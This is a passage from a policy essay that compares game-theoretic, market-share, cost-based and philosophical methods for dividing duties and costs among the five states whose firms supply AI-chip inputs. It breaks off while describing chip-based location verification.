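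If all five states are needed to make a chip, the first four to arrive can't make one, so only the last adds anything. The five states can arrive in 120 orders, and each comes last in 24 of them, so each state's share is 24/120, or 20 percent.

The shares are the same if the drafter measures what states can prevent instead of what they can produce. Suppose the five states leave one at a time. The first departure stops production of the chip and the other four change nothing. Each state is equally likely to leave first, so each gets an equal share. More generally, in any such game, the Shapley value of what groups can make equals the Shapley value of what they can stop. A government therefore can't lower its share by arguing that the agreement is about restraint rather than manufacture.

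#### When one input is partly replaceable

Now let the United States make 20 percent of the HBM. Without South Korea, the other four can make a fifth of the chips. With South Korea, the group can make all of them. The game is a mixture of two simpler ones:

*v* = 0.2 × (four states needed) + 0.8 × (five states needed)

South Korea has no part in the first game and gets a fifth of the second, so its share is 0.8/5 = 16 percent. Each of the other four states gets 0.2/4 + 0.8/5 = 21 percent. With Micron's actual 18 percent instead of 20 percent, South Korea would get 16.4 percent and the others 20.9 percent each.

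More generally, if the others could keep a fraction *r* of output going without South Korea, its share is (1 − *r*)/5 and each other state's share is 1/5 + *r*/20. These shares depend on output after a refusal, which current market share may not predict. If American plants had enough spare capacity to maintain half of chip output, South Korea's share would drop to 10 percent, even if it had 80 percent of sales. The drafter also has to choose a time horizon, because *r* is larger three years after a refusal than after three months.

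A Japanese official might reasonably object that Micron's memory raises Japan's share from 20 to 21 percent, though Japan has done nothing differently. The share rises because the chips made with Micron's memory need Japanese coating machines as much as they need American designs, so the Shapley value divides them equally among four states instead of five.

#### Why a yes-or-no version goes wrong

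The yes-or-no test of which states are necessary overlooks South Korea because it ignores volume. Ignoring volume distorts the Shapley value too. If any amount of American memory counts as enough, South Korea adds nothing to any group, which makes it a "null player" in game theory. Its share falls from 16 percent to zero, and the other states' shares rise to 25 percent each.

Requiring a minimum volume doesn't solve the problem, because the drafter could move a fifth of the bill by choosing the threshold. South Korea's share returns to 20 percent if the threshold is half of present output, and is zero again if it is a tenth. Measuring output as a quantity prevents this.

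Shapley's example of a market in gloves measures quantity in the same way. Some traders own left gloves, others own right gloves, and only pairs have value, so the total value depends on how many gloves there are of the scarcer kind. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets two-thirds of the pair's value and each owner of a right glove gets one-sixth. A competitive market would drive the price of right gloves to zero, but the Shapley value gives their owners a share because either of them could complete the pair.

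Ferey and Dehez find the same shares in a pollution case. The fish in a pond die once it contains 75 units of poison. One firm has poured in 50 units and two others 30 each. Killing the fish takes the first firm's poison and that of either other firm, so the first firm bears two-thirds of the damage and the others a sixth each. A replaceable party can therefore still bear a share of the responsibility, even in a yes-or-no game.

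South Korea gets no share of responsibility in the yes-or-no chip game because Micron and the American designers count as one player. If Micron were a separate player, South Korea would complete a chip whenever it arrived after the four needed players but before Micron. That happens in one order out of 30, so South Korea and Micron would each get 3.3 percent. Only the list of players differs between the two versions, since the chips and factories are the same. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes the general point that such Shapley scores are meant for comparing players within one model, not across models.

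#### What the formula assumes

The case for using this rule is that no other rule has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the whole, players in identical positions get equal shares, a null player gets nothing, and the shares for two games added together equal the sum of the shares for each. The last property justifies splitting the memory example into a 20 percent part and an 80 percent part. Ferey and Dehez defend it with a case of two damaged fish farms, where the polluters should owe the same whether a court hears the claims together or separately. For the chip states, it means that four quarterly bills add up to the same amount as one annual bill.

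*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern 2019) uses the same formula to divide a group's blame. It also reports an objection from the philosopher Cooper, who compares some group outcomes to a stew. The stew's flavor comes from how the ingredients combine, so there may be no fact about how much of it came from the carrots. An AI chip looks like an outcome of this kind. The objection counts against the claim to have discovered that the Netherlands is 20 percent responsible for a chip, but it matters less to a finance ministry, which has to divide the bill somehow even if there is no fact about each state's share of responsibility.

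Friedenberg and Halpern measure how much each group could have lowered the chance of a bad outcome, rather than what it can make, and reduce that figure according to the cost of acting differently. In their example, a committee fails to pass a useful bill. Two members have the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost the first 2,000 units and the second 500. The first gets a blame score of 0.073 and the second 0.120. A chip agreement could use the same method to give a larger share of responsibility to a state that can refuse at lower cost. This would require an estimate of each state's cost of refusing, which its government would have a reason to exaggerate.

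Some of the outcome may not be attributable to any of the players. Using published cancer rates, Luo and colleagues attribute 51.8 percent of the worker's cancer to smoking, 45.6 percent to asbestos and 2.7 percent to a background risk that neither exposure explains. They average over the ways the cancer could have come about, much as the memory example averages over two kinds of chip production. For AI chips, the background would be the chips that outsiders can make without any input from the five states. Huawei's output is an imperfect example because it relies on stockpiled foreign memory and DUV machines bought abroad.

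### Dividing by stage, then by market share

Negotiators may find it more natural to weight the four stages of production equally, at 25 percent each, and then divide each stage among the states according to market share. For simplicity, this example assumes that American companies do all of the design and Taiwan does all of the fabrication and packaging. Evertiq's equipment shares give the United States 47 percent of the tools stage, Japan 26 percent and the European Union 18 percent. South Korea has 80 percent of the memory stage and the United States has 20 percent.

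The American share is then 25 points for design, 11.75 for tools and 5 for memory, or about 42 percent in all. Taiwan gets 25 percent, South Korea 20 percent, Japan 6.5 percent and the European Union 4.5 percent. The remaining 2.25 percent belongs to toolmakers elsewhere.

The method is practical because it uses published numbers and a minister can check it on a pocket calculator. A country gains nothing by reorganizing its companies, because their market shares add up to the same total. Unlike the basic Shapley calculation, the method also accounts for the United States appearing at several stages.

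However, its result for tools is hard to defend. The Netherlands gets at most 4.5 percent, despite ASML's monopoly on EUV scanners. Equipment revenue covers every kind of machine for every kind of chip, and a dollar spent on easily replaced equipment counts as much as a dollar spent on a scanner. Japan likewise gets only 6.5 percent, despite its near-monopoly on coating machines.

The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players grouped into unions, helps to locate the mistake. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) studies this value, which averages only over orders in which the members of each union arrive one after another. If the four stages are the unions, and American design, American tools and Micron are separate players, each stage again gets 25 percent. Within memory, South Korea gets 20 points and Micron 5, in proportion to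 their market shares. Within tools, the American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers get 8.3 points each, because a factory needs all three.

Market share works as a measure of contribution when suppliers are interchangeable, as they are for memory but not for tools. Splitting the tool stage equally among the three toolmaking states would give the United States about 38 percent of the total responsibility, Taiwan 25, South Korea 20, and Japan and the Netherlands 8.3 each.

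The choice of stages also needs to be justified, because it affects each state's share. If packaging became a separate stage, each of the five stages would carry 20 percent. Taiwan's share would rise from 25 to 40 percent, while the American share would fall to about 33 percent and South Korea's to 16, even if every state produced exactly what it does now. If EUV lithography were made a separate stage instead, the Dutch share would rise to 20 percent. Taiwan therefore has an obvious reason to describe fabrication and packaging as one process, and the Netherlands has an obvious reason to describe scanners as one tool among many.

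Choosing the wrong market can have almost as large an effect. Using the American share of all chip design (51 percent) instead of the American share for chips covered by the agreement (100 percent) would cut the American total from 42 percent to about 30 percent.

### Following the money in a chip

Component cost seems to avoid these arguments about players and stages, because buyers have already put a price on each part. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the parts of their AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025, memory accounted for 63 percent of that spending, advanced packaging for 15 percent, processor dies for 13 percent and auxiliary parts for 10 percent (the total exceeds 100 due to rounding).

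With the same 80–20 split of memory, South Korea gets about 50 percent and the United States about 13 percent. Taiwan gets about 28 percent for dies and packaging. There is no country breakdown for the auxiliary 10 percent, which includes substrates, circuit boards and final assembly.

These figures are estimates from financial filings and analysts' reports, since prices vary by contract. Epoch AI puts memory's share at 60 to 67 percent if only the cost of memory is uncertain, and at 54 to 73 percent if memory's cost is at one extreme and all the other costs are at the opposite one. Under the wider range, South Korea's share is between 43 and 58 percent. South Korea stays ahead of Taiwan throughout that range, so measurement error is not the main weakness of this method.

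A bigger weakness is that cost shares follow prices. Memory's share was only 52 percent at the start of 2024, and Epoch AI expected it to rise again in 2026 because supply was tight and prices were rising. If the price of memory rose by half while all other costs and South Korea's output stayed the same, memory's share would go from 63 to about 71 percent and South Korea's from 50 to 57. A price collapse would lower South Korea's share just as arbitrarily.

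Dividing responsibility by cost also assigns no share to chip design or chipmaking tools. TSMC recovers what it paid for a Dutch scanner through the price of its wafers, so the scanner's cost appears under Taiwan. Likewise, the cost of the scanners and etchers used to make memory appears under South Korea. Reassigning these costs to the toolmakers' countries would require company data that Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't include.

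The designer's contribution appears only in the selling price. If an American designer's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, is 75 percent, it keeps $75 of every $100. About $3 more goes to American memory makers, which brings the United States' share to about 78 percent. South Korea's share falls to about 13 percent and Taiwan's to 7 percent. The United States overtakes South Korea once the margin exceeds about 27 percent, so the exact margin hardly affects the ranking.

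A high margin may reflect good engineering, but it also reflects scarcity, software that ties customers to one brand, and bargaining power over suppliers. A company that uses its own chips, as Google and Amazon do, may have no margin to measure, since there may be no market sale to set a price. According to Epoch AI, the component costs also exclude the networking, cooling and buildings that a working data center needs. Including them would bring more countries into the calculation and reduce the shares of those already counted.

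### The results side by side

The table uses the same simplified chain throughout. The 20 percent American share of memory and the 75 percent margin are illustrative. Percentages are rounded, and the Dutch entry in the market-share row covers the whole European Union.

| Measure | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Netherlands | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, all five needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
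| Shapley value, all five needed | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Shapley value, US makes 20% of HBM | 21% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 21% | – |
| Shapley value, any US memory counts as enough | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% | – |
| Equal stages, market share within each | 42% | 25% | 20% | 6.5% | 4.5% (EU) | 2% |
| Equal stages, tools split equally | 38% | 25% | 20% | 8% | 8% | – |
| Component cost | 13% | 28% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
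| Component cost plus a 75% margin | 78% | 7% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Every government could find a row that suits it. If a larger share means a larger bill, the United States would prefer component cost without the margin, Taiwan would prefer component cost with the margin, and South Korea would prefer the yes-or-no Shapley game. Japan and the Netherlands would prefer either version of component cost. Averaging the rows would not be neutral, because they measure different things and anyone could shift the average by adding another variant.

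### Splitting and merging the players

The Shapley value is particularly sensitive to who counts as one player. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) works out the effect for games in which every player is needed. Each of *n* players starts with a share of 1/*n*. If one of them splits into *m* + 1 players, those players together get (*m* + 1)/(*n* + *m*).

If the United States counts as three players, one each for design, design software and tools, and all three are needed, its total share rises from 1/5 to 3/7, or 43 percent, and every other state's share falls to 14 percent. The American share is then close to that in the stage-by-stage calculation, because counting industries separately has much the same effect as counting stages.

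The same problem arises in Europe. If Germany joins as a sixth needed state because it supplies optics and lasers for ASML's scanners, the combined share of Germany and the Netherlands is a third. If the European Union joins as a single member instead, its share is a fifth for the same scanners. Japan and the Netherlands could likewise cut their combined share from 40 percent to 25 percent by forming a toolmakers' bloc, and the other three states would make up the difference.

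Aziz and Paterson treat a share as a benefit, so their players want to split into several. If a share is a burden, governments will want to appear as one player instead. When not every player is needed, splitting can raise a player's total, lower it or leave it unchanged, so a rule that everyone must register as a single country would not always favor the same side.

Shapley shows that in a model of small farmers who pool land and labor, splitting the players into even smaller ones makes no significant difference. But the chip chain has a few large players, each able to stop production, so splitting them has a large effect, and they are the states an agreement would have to include.

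Splitting has less effect on the other measures. If a state splits in a chain where every player is needed, each part still has a degree of responsibility of 1, although the total across all players rises. Market shares and component costs are additive, so two countries that merge have the sum of their separate shares. Changing the stages can still alter a stage-weighted result, and a merger between a supplier and a designer can turn a component's price into an internal transfer that outsiders can't observe.

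### Matching the measure to the job

The but-for test and the degree of responsibility help decide who could prevent production. A state that scores 1 for a given outcome can stop it alone, so it may warrant a full duty to guard its stage. The scores can total more than 1 without causing a problem here, because several states can each have a full duty to prevent the same outcome. Courts sometimes go further and assign full responsibility for conduct that only raised the risk of harm. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, which Luo and colleagues discuss, the UK Supreme Court held an employer fully responsible for a cancer even though exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18 percent.

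When several defendants are each liable for the whole of a loss, the victim may collect all of it from one of them, who then seeks contributions from the rest. Ferey and Dehez recommend the Shapley value as a benchmark for setting those contributions. It would also suit a chip agreement in which each state carries out its own preventive duty in full and the states divide the shared expenses afterwards.

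The choice of measure also affects incentives. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that liability based on the but-for test can lead to an inefficient equilibrium, while the Shapley value gives injurers the right incentives when they act at the same time. That condition fits a joint decision about export rules better than a supply chain in which one company's work follows another's.

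The Shapley value is most useful when an input is becoming easier to replace, because the supplying state's share then declines gradually instead of disappearing on the day a rival appears. It tells us little when all the states are equally needed, because it then gives each an equal share. A weighted version can instead divide the total in proportion to whatever weights the parties choose. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) argues that this version corresponds to a two-step method in American tort law, which apportions first by causation and then by responsibility. The weights need a moral or political justification, which the causal facts cannot provide.

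For an ordinary annual budget, the stage-weighted method is easier to explain and update. The parties should divide the memory share by output, split the tool share equally among the states whose machines a factory cannot do without, and leave out markets for unrelated chips. They should also agree on the stages and members before anyone calculates the shares, because afterwards every government will know how a change to the list would affect its own share.

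Component cost is a poor measure of each state's contribution, but it shows where a levy could raise money. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, so a 1 percent levy would have raised roughly $520 million. If memory makers paid the levy, South Korea would not necessarily bear the cost, because in a tight market the makers could probably pass much of it on to the American companies that buy their memory.

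## Choosing the grounds for dividing duties

A government might agree that its companies supply a fifth of what goes into an AI chip and still ask why that obliges it to do anything. Possible grounds for a duty are that the country earns money from the sale, that it could prevent the harm more easily than others, or that it knew who the buyer was. Which state has the duty often depends on which ground is used.

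### Five grounds applied to five states

The British political philosopher David Miller uses "remedial responsibility" to mean a special obligation to put a bad situation right. In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), he looked for a way to assign it when many agents could act. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) takes from his work six connections that can single out an agent: causing the situation, being answerable for it through one's own agency (with or without blame), being to blame for it, being able to remedy it, benefiting from it, and having a special relationship with the victims.

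Which connection matters most depends on the case. If a mountaineer is badly hurt, Collins suggests, perhaps the strongest member of the team should take him down the mountain, in case he needs carrying. If the injury is slight, his closest friend may be a better choice. If a teammate caused the injury, she may owe him help.

Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that Miller's flexible approach can leave a state that caused suffering with no duty to remedy it. Among the chip states, the one best placed to stop a dangerous project could have to do all the work and pay for it, while the one that profited most did neither.

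An AI disaster could hurt people anywhere, so special relationships with the victims are little help in dividing duties among the five states. The useful grounds are how much each state contributes to the harm, how much it benefits, how able it is to prevent harm, and what it knows about how the buyer will use the chips. Equal division is the usual fallback when the states can't agree.

The United States contributes most by the stage-weighted shares, and it also benefits most, because its designers keep most of the selling price. But the same amount of chip income matters more to a smaller economy. On the illustrative figures used earlier, American chip income is about 6 times South Korea's and 11 times Taiwan's, while the American economy is roughly 15 times the size of South Korea's and 30 times the size of Taiwan's. South Korea and Taiwan therefore gain more than twice as much as the United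 States relative to the size of their economies.

Companies further from the buyer know less about how the chips will be used. American designers deal with the companies that run data centers, and the US government inspects some exports. TSMC sees the design file but may not know who will rent the finished chips. A toolmaker knows which factory it is supplying, but not what that factory's customers will do years later. If duties depended only on what governments knew, governments would have a reason not to ask, so duties should also depend on what they ought to have known.

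A state's capacity to act depends on the task. Taiwan is best placed to stop a particular AI processor, and the Netherlands is best placed to stop new leading-edge chip factories from being built.

Equal division needs no measurements. The philosopher Avia Pasternak, whom Collins discusses, defends it as part of acting in solidarity. For example, people who push a car out of the mud together deserve equal thanks. Collins replies that if they push it too far and run over the owner's cat, the person who was watching the road should take most of the blame. Equal shares also weaken each member's reason to be careful, because a chip state with lax customs officers would bear only a fifth of the burden of whatever they missed.

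| Ground | States in order, from most to least responsible |
|---|---|
| Causal contribution, equal stages | United States; Taiwan; South Korea; Japan and the Netherlands |
| Chip income | United States; South Korea; Taiwan; toolmaking states hard to measure |
| Chip income relative to the economy | Taiwan; South Korea; United States; toolmaking states hard to measure |
| Capacity to stop a processor at the foundry | Taiwan; South Korea and the United States; Japan and the Netherlands |
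| Capacity to prevent new leading-edge factories | Netherlands; Japan and the United States; Taiwan and South Korea |
| Knowledge of the use | United States; Taiwan and South Korea; Japan and the Netherlands |
| Equal division | All the same |

Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and climate change*, expects negotiators to choose the principles that suit their own countries. Miller still thinks arguing from principles helps, because a government that has to state a principle can't simply propose that everyone else act while it does nothing.

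### How far back to count

Miller argues against holding countries responsible for all their historical emissions. He says that before about 1985, emitters could not have been expected to know that they were causing dangerous warming. They may still be liable even if they aren't to blame, just as a factory owner who unknowingly poisons a river may have to clean it up. His stronger argument is that the early emissions might have done little harm by themselves. Damage grows faster than emissions do and may jump at certain thresholds, so how much damage there is depends largely on how much later emitters chose to emit.

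AI chips may also have a threshold, if a few thousand are harmless but a cluster of 100,000 is not. Miller contrasts the early emitters with ten travelers who load their bags onto one camel. The camel collapses when the ninth traveler adds her bags, but all ten share the responsibility because anyone could have predicted the collapse. The chip states are now in the travelers' position. When South Korea lets a shipment of memory leave for Taiwan, its officials can find out which processors the memory is for and roughly how many TSMC will make. A sale in 2015, when nobody was building clusters of that size, is a much weaker ground for a duty.

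### Capacity, power and collective ability

Capacity can mean how well an agent could do something or how little the agent would sacrifice by doing it. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) quotes Miller's example of a strong but fearful swimmer. If he swims only slightly better than the next person on the beach but would suffer far more during the rescue, it isn't obvious that he should go. The paper replies that capacity includes only ability and opportunity. Someone who would ruin his work clothes is just as able to save a drowning child as someone in a swimsuit.

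That narrower meaning suits the chip states better, because they can share costs but not abilities.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied another supply chain in which nobody seemed to be responsible, that of clothing made in sweatshops. The retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and an order could pass through an importer, an exporter, a contractor and several subcontractors before it reached the people who sewed the clothes. The factory owner could blame pressure from the exporter, who could blame the retailer.

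Young calls the usual approach, which is to find the people at fault, the liability model. Finding them tends to clear everyone else. She keeps this model for crimes such as beating workers, but adds a social connection model, under which everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, does not require blame, and can be met only by acting with others.

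Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) summarizes a talk in which Young suggested four considerations for deciding how much each participant should do: a participant's power to change the process, privilege within it, interest in changing it, and collective ability, meaning access to groups that can organize others.

The United States has the most power and privilege, since it is strong at several stages and its companies earn the most. The Netherlands has great power over one machine but much less privilege. The five states barely differ in interest, because all their populations could suffer. Taiwan differs from the rest in collective ability. It has enormous power over chip production, but few governments recognize it as a state, so convening an agreement would be harder for it than carrying out a task at home. The Netherlands can work through the European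 Union.

Young thought it pointless to seek compensation in proportion to each participant's contribution, because nobody can trace what each one caused in an industry like clothing. The AI chip chain has far fewer companies at its critical stages, and their output is better documented, so drafters can divide costs more precisely than she thought possible for clothing.

### Supplying the means of harm

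The five states seldom use the chips to harm anyone themselves. Their involvement fits a category that Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, two philosophers who wrote about global poverty, call enabling harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, uses a cart on a hill to distinguish it from doing and allowing harm. If Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill at the bottom, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If a rock would have stopped the cart and Sue takes the rock away, she enables harm.

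Barry and Øverland test whether an agent is relevant to the harm because of something she did, and whether a complete causal process runs from that action to the victim. Doing harm passes both tests, allowing harm passes neither, and enabling harm passes only the first. They hold that enablers may have to bear greater burdens to protect the victims than people who allowed the harm, but lesser burdens than those who did it. They reason that people who do harm have more control over whether their actions burden others.

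A government that licenses a chip export has acted, but any harm also depends on what a developer later decides to do. If the government is an enabler in Barry and Øverland's sense, it owes less than the developer and more than a bystander. This doesn't help rank the five chip states, since all of them are enablers, but it does suggest that their combined burden shouldn't exceed what the agreement requires of the developers and the states that regulate them.

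Drafters should reject any claim by a government with no export rules that it merely allowed its companies to sell. Otherwise, a state could reduce its duties by closing its licensing office.

Woollard questions where doing harm ends and enabling it begins. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward Victor, and his own car would stop it. If Bob drives the car away, she thinks Bob does harm, even though he has only removed a barrier. She also points out that a bank transfer or a new law can be part of an unbroken sequence without transferring any physical energy. Barry and Øverland confine their analysis to simpler cases, so applying it to export licenses extends their theory.

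### What emissions accounting learned

Climate accountants have worked for decades on products that involve many countries. They can assign a ton of carbon dioxide to the country where a factory released it (producer responsibility), to the country where people bought the product (consumer responsibility), or to those who earned income by supplying the inputs (supplier responsibility). Chen, Xu and Gao write in *Reconciling Producer and Consumer Responsibilities* that the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol rest mainly on producer responsibility, which overlooks the carbon embodied in trade.

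For AI, the producer would be the developer whose system causes harm, and the consumers would be the people who use its services. Enabler responsibility is closest to supplier responsibility.

Using several of these methods together leads to double counting. *Shared Producer and Consumer Responsibility* describes how this happened with the Ecological Footprint, a measure of human demands on nature. The method had assigned the full impact of a product to its consumers. When companies began to calculate their own footprints, the sum for producers and consumers exceeded the national total.

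Gallego and Lenzen, in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, divide the impact among everyone in the chain so that the total stays correct. In a simple chain, each company keeps a fraction *β* of the responsibility that reaches it and passes on the rest:

kept = *β* × (own impact + responsibility received)

passed on = (1 − *β*) × (own impact + responsibility received)

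The last party keeps whatever is left. If a steelmaker emits 100 tons and *β* is one-half throughout, the steelmaker keeps 50 tons, the carmaker 25, the dealer 12.5 and the driver 12.5.

The division of responsibility then depends on *β*. Lenzen and his coauthors later tied it to value added, the part of a product's value that a company creates itself, as a rough measure of the company's control over production. In *Distance-based shared responsibility*, Temurshoev and Ronald Miller propose using a sector's distance from the original inputs instead.

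The same rule could run backward from an AI developer to its suppliers. With *β* at one-half, the developer would keep 50 percent of the responsibility, the chip designer 25, the foundry 12.5 and the toolmaker 12.5. A longer chain would shrink the toolmaker's share further, even though the toolmaker might be the hardest supplier to replace. Tying *β* to value added would bring back the problem of high profit margins, because a designer that added three-quarters of a chip's value would keep three-quarters of the responsibility that reached it.

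*Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Supply Chains*, by Sosic, Cui, Sanjith Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, treats dividing responsibility for emissions as a cooperative game and uses the Shapley value. If a group of companies is responsible for every ton that any of its members influences, the Shapley value divides each ton equally among the companies that influence it. Suppose a foundry, a designer and a retailer all influence 60 tons, and the designer and retailer alone influence another 30. The foundry is assigned 20 tons and the other two 35 each. No group of companies is assigned more than its members influenced. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* studies such jointly produced emissions under a carbon tax and under a company's internal carbon price.

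Shares of responsibility can add up to the correct total and still give each party too little reason to act. *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* traces much of this problem to emissions that several companies influence together. If two companies could each prevent the same ton of emissions but each pays for only half of it, each has only half the incentive to prevent it. Charging both for the whole ton would restore the incentive. Giving each chip state full responsibility for guarding its own stage of the supply chain would do much the same.

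The analogy with emissions fails in how contributions combine. Emissions add up, so a country that emits 10 tons less lowers the total by about 10 tons, whatever other countries do. Chip production requires every input, so once one irreplaceable input is missing, withholding a second has no further effect. Similarly, if all five states reduced their supply by a tenth, output would fall by about a tenth, not by half.

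Countries can share climate cuts by each doing a little, wherever it is cheapest. A refusal to supply chips, however, works best if at least one state completely withholds an irreplaceable input. States then have to share the burden through payment, since each withholding a fifth of its supply would achieve much less. Chips also lack a measure of harm comparable to a ton of gas, because a processor's contribution to harm depends on its user. The same processor might run a hospital's scheduling system or help train a dangerous model.

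### What the law says after a wrong

When several states share in one wrongful act, the injured state can hold each of them responsible under Article 47 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The injured state can't collect more than its loss, and the article doesn't prevent a state that pays from seeking contributions from the others.

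*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) also covers separate wrongful acts that together cause one indivisible injury, including injuries that no state could have caused alone. In one of its examples, Morocco planned a tourist resort that threatened a protected bird's habitat, and France provided funding. The secretariat of the relevant wildlife convention took the position that the funding would make France responsible too.

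Under these principles, a state that helps another state commit a wrong shares responsibility if it knew or should have known the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful for the helping state. Every responsible state owes full reparation for the injury unless its contribution was negligible. A state that pays in full can recover from the others, but the principle on recovery gives no formula for their shares.

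The Guiding Principles are a scholarly proposal, not a treaty. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) argues that they make the law more complex. The bigger limitation for the chip states is that shared responsibility requires each state to have broken an international obligation. A government that lawfully exports memory to a careless private laboratory may have contributed to a disaster without breaking any such obligation. The laboratory's conduct also wouldn't normally count as its home state's conduct, so there might be no wrongful act by another state for the exporting government to have assisted.

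The law therefore divides liability after a breach but doesn't assign in advance the duty to inspect a foundry or stop servicing a scanner. An agreement has to create those duties first, and the rules on shared responsibility could then apply to states that fail to perform them.

### Objections to enabler responsibility

The chip states can object that their products are general-purpose. Most AI chips will be used for harmless work, and a steelmaker isn't held responsible for every knife made from its steel. This is a good argument against refusing all sales, but a weaker one against lighter duties, such as reporting large orders or checking who will operate a very large cluster. A duty also doesn't have to imply that the sale was wrong. Adams (2014) argues that people can become responsible for a bad outcome because they ran a risk that was reasonable and right to run, and that such responsibility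 is often shared. A state could approve a useful export and still owe part of the cost of monitoring it.

Suppliers keep some responsibility even though developers freely decide what to do with the chips. That freedom reduces what a supplier owes and gives the developer's own government the first duty to regulate. But a supplier can sometimes foresee the developer's decision, and the legal test for assistance already depends on what a state knew or should have known. Toolmakers also continue to provide repairs and spare parts, so a government that learns of a dangerous use can intervene in the next delivery, even if it had no reason to stop the first.

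The hardest objection to answer is that someone else would have sold the same thing. Barry and Øverland's theory gives it some support by making an exception for overdetermined harm, which would have happened without the agent. Nollkaemper and colleagues take the opposite view. In their example, pollution from 15 states is enough to wipe out a species, and five more states add to it. The extra five share responsibility too, since otherwise a state could escape responsibility merely because others had already done enough damage. But all 20 states have broken an obligation, so the example can't show that a lawful exporter owes anything.

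Whether a state can excuse a sale by saying that another seller would fill the order should depend on who that seller is. If South Korea points to Micron and the United States points to SK hynix, an agreement between the two countries removes both excuses. If the other seller is Chinese and outside the agreement, the excuse may be true. In that case, the state has no duty to withhold, but it still has to report sales and share costs.

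Countries outside the agreement have a different complaint, which is that restrictions could keep them from building their own AI industries even though they never shared in the profits from chips. Participants in the workshop behind *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* warned of a growing knowledge divide, and the paper identifies export controls and the high cost of entry as barriers that exclude smaller economies.

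Miller discusses a similar complaint that early industrializers used more than their share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon and left less for others. He recalls John Locke's argument that taking land could be fair even when too little remained for latecomers, if they ended up better off overall. By that standard, the chip states could restrict sales of chips and tools to poorer countries only if they offered something of comparable value, such as affordable access to computing power in monitored data centers. They shouldn't ask those countries to help pay for the restrictions. Miller's own proposal for climate costs likewise separates societies with endemic poverty from the rest before dividing the burden.

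### Tasks by capacity, costs by benefit and contribution

Collins imagines five teenagers moving furniture for pocket money. Tim isn't watching his step, stumbles on the stairs and lets a bookcase slide onto a child's foot. For the next few seconds only capacity matters, and everyone should lift as hard as they can. But Collins thinks Tim should pay the medical bill if the duty to pay comes entirely from his carelessness, and that a friend who took great care should pay nothing.

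She writes about how a group divides a duty among its members, but the distinction also works for states in an agreement. Tasks should go to the states that can perform them. Taiwan should check designs at the foundry even if it earned less from them than the United States did, because American inspectors can't order TSMC to stop a production line in Taiwan. Costs can be divided on other grounds, because governments can transfer money to each other. This also answers much of Brooks's objection, since a state that profited from the risk can't leave the costs to the state that has to control it.

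When a duty has more than one source, Collins first divides the cost among the sources by their strength, then divides each part among the members according to how far that source applies to them. Suppose the five states need $1 billion and decide that benefit should count twice as much as contribution. They would divide two-thirds of the bill in proportion to chip income and one-third in proportion to the stage-weighted shares. On the earlier illustrative figures, the United States would pay about $650 million, South Korea $150 million and Taiwan $130 million. Japan and the Netherlands would pay just under $30 million each, and suppliers elsewhere would account for the remainder.

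If the whole $1 billion were the Dutch loss from a refused sale, the Netherlands would perform the task and the others would cover about 97 percent of the loss. The Dutch share is probably too low, because this measure of chip income omits the toolmakers' earnings. The two-to-one weighting is also a political choice.

For climate costs, Miller prefers equal sacrifice, under which every society that isn't poor bears the same cost per person, measured in lost economic growth. If $1 billion were divided by population, the United States would pay about $610 million, Japan $220 million, South Korea $90 million, Taiwan $40 million and the Netherlands $30 million. Japan would pay nearly eight times as much as under the first method, solely because of its population. Equal sacrifice suits a burden that every rich society helped to create through ordinary consumption. It is less suitable here because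 a few industries earn most of the income, but a limit on the cost per person could protect a small state from an extreme bill.

A state that alone can perform a task should normally perform it even at high cost, but it should be entitled to compensation. If the other states refuse to pay, it has a reasonable case for doing less. Miller expects that when states can't be forced to keep an agreement, they will comply only if they think its costs are fair and can see that others are complying. He would also let each country choose how to meet its target. Under that approach, the Netherlands could spread its part of the cost across all taxpayers or leave some of it with ASML's shareholders, as long as the refusal took effect.

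## What the United States can owe for design and software

If tasks should go to the states that can perform them, the first tasks for the United States are those that only a chip's designer can do. The designer decides which circuits and secret keys go into a chip, and therefore what the chip can report about itself. It signs the firmware, the built-in software whose signature the chip checks before running it. It knows who first buys its chips, and its order to the foundry determines how many are made. TSMC can refuse to manufacture a design, but it can't add a function to one or update a processor already in a Malaysian data center.

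The makers of design software learn about a project even earlier, because a company laying out a chip for a leading-edge process usually needs a license from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA long before a foundry has a design to manufacture.

The United States could owe four duties. It could require its designers to build security functions into their chips and keep a register of first sales. It could also license design software and give inspectors the specifications they need to check a data center.

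### Location checks and other security functions

A chip can help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

distance ≤ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

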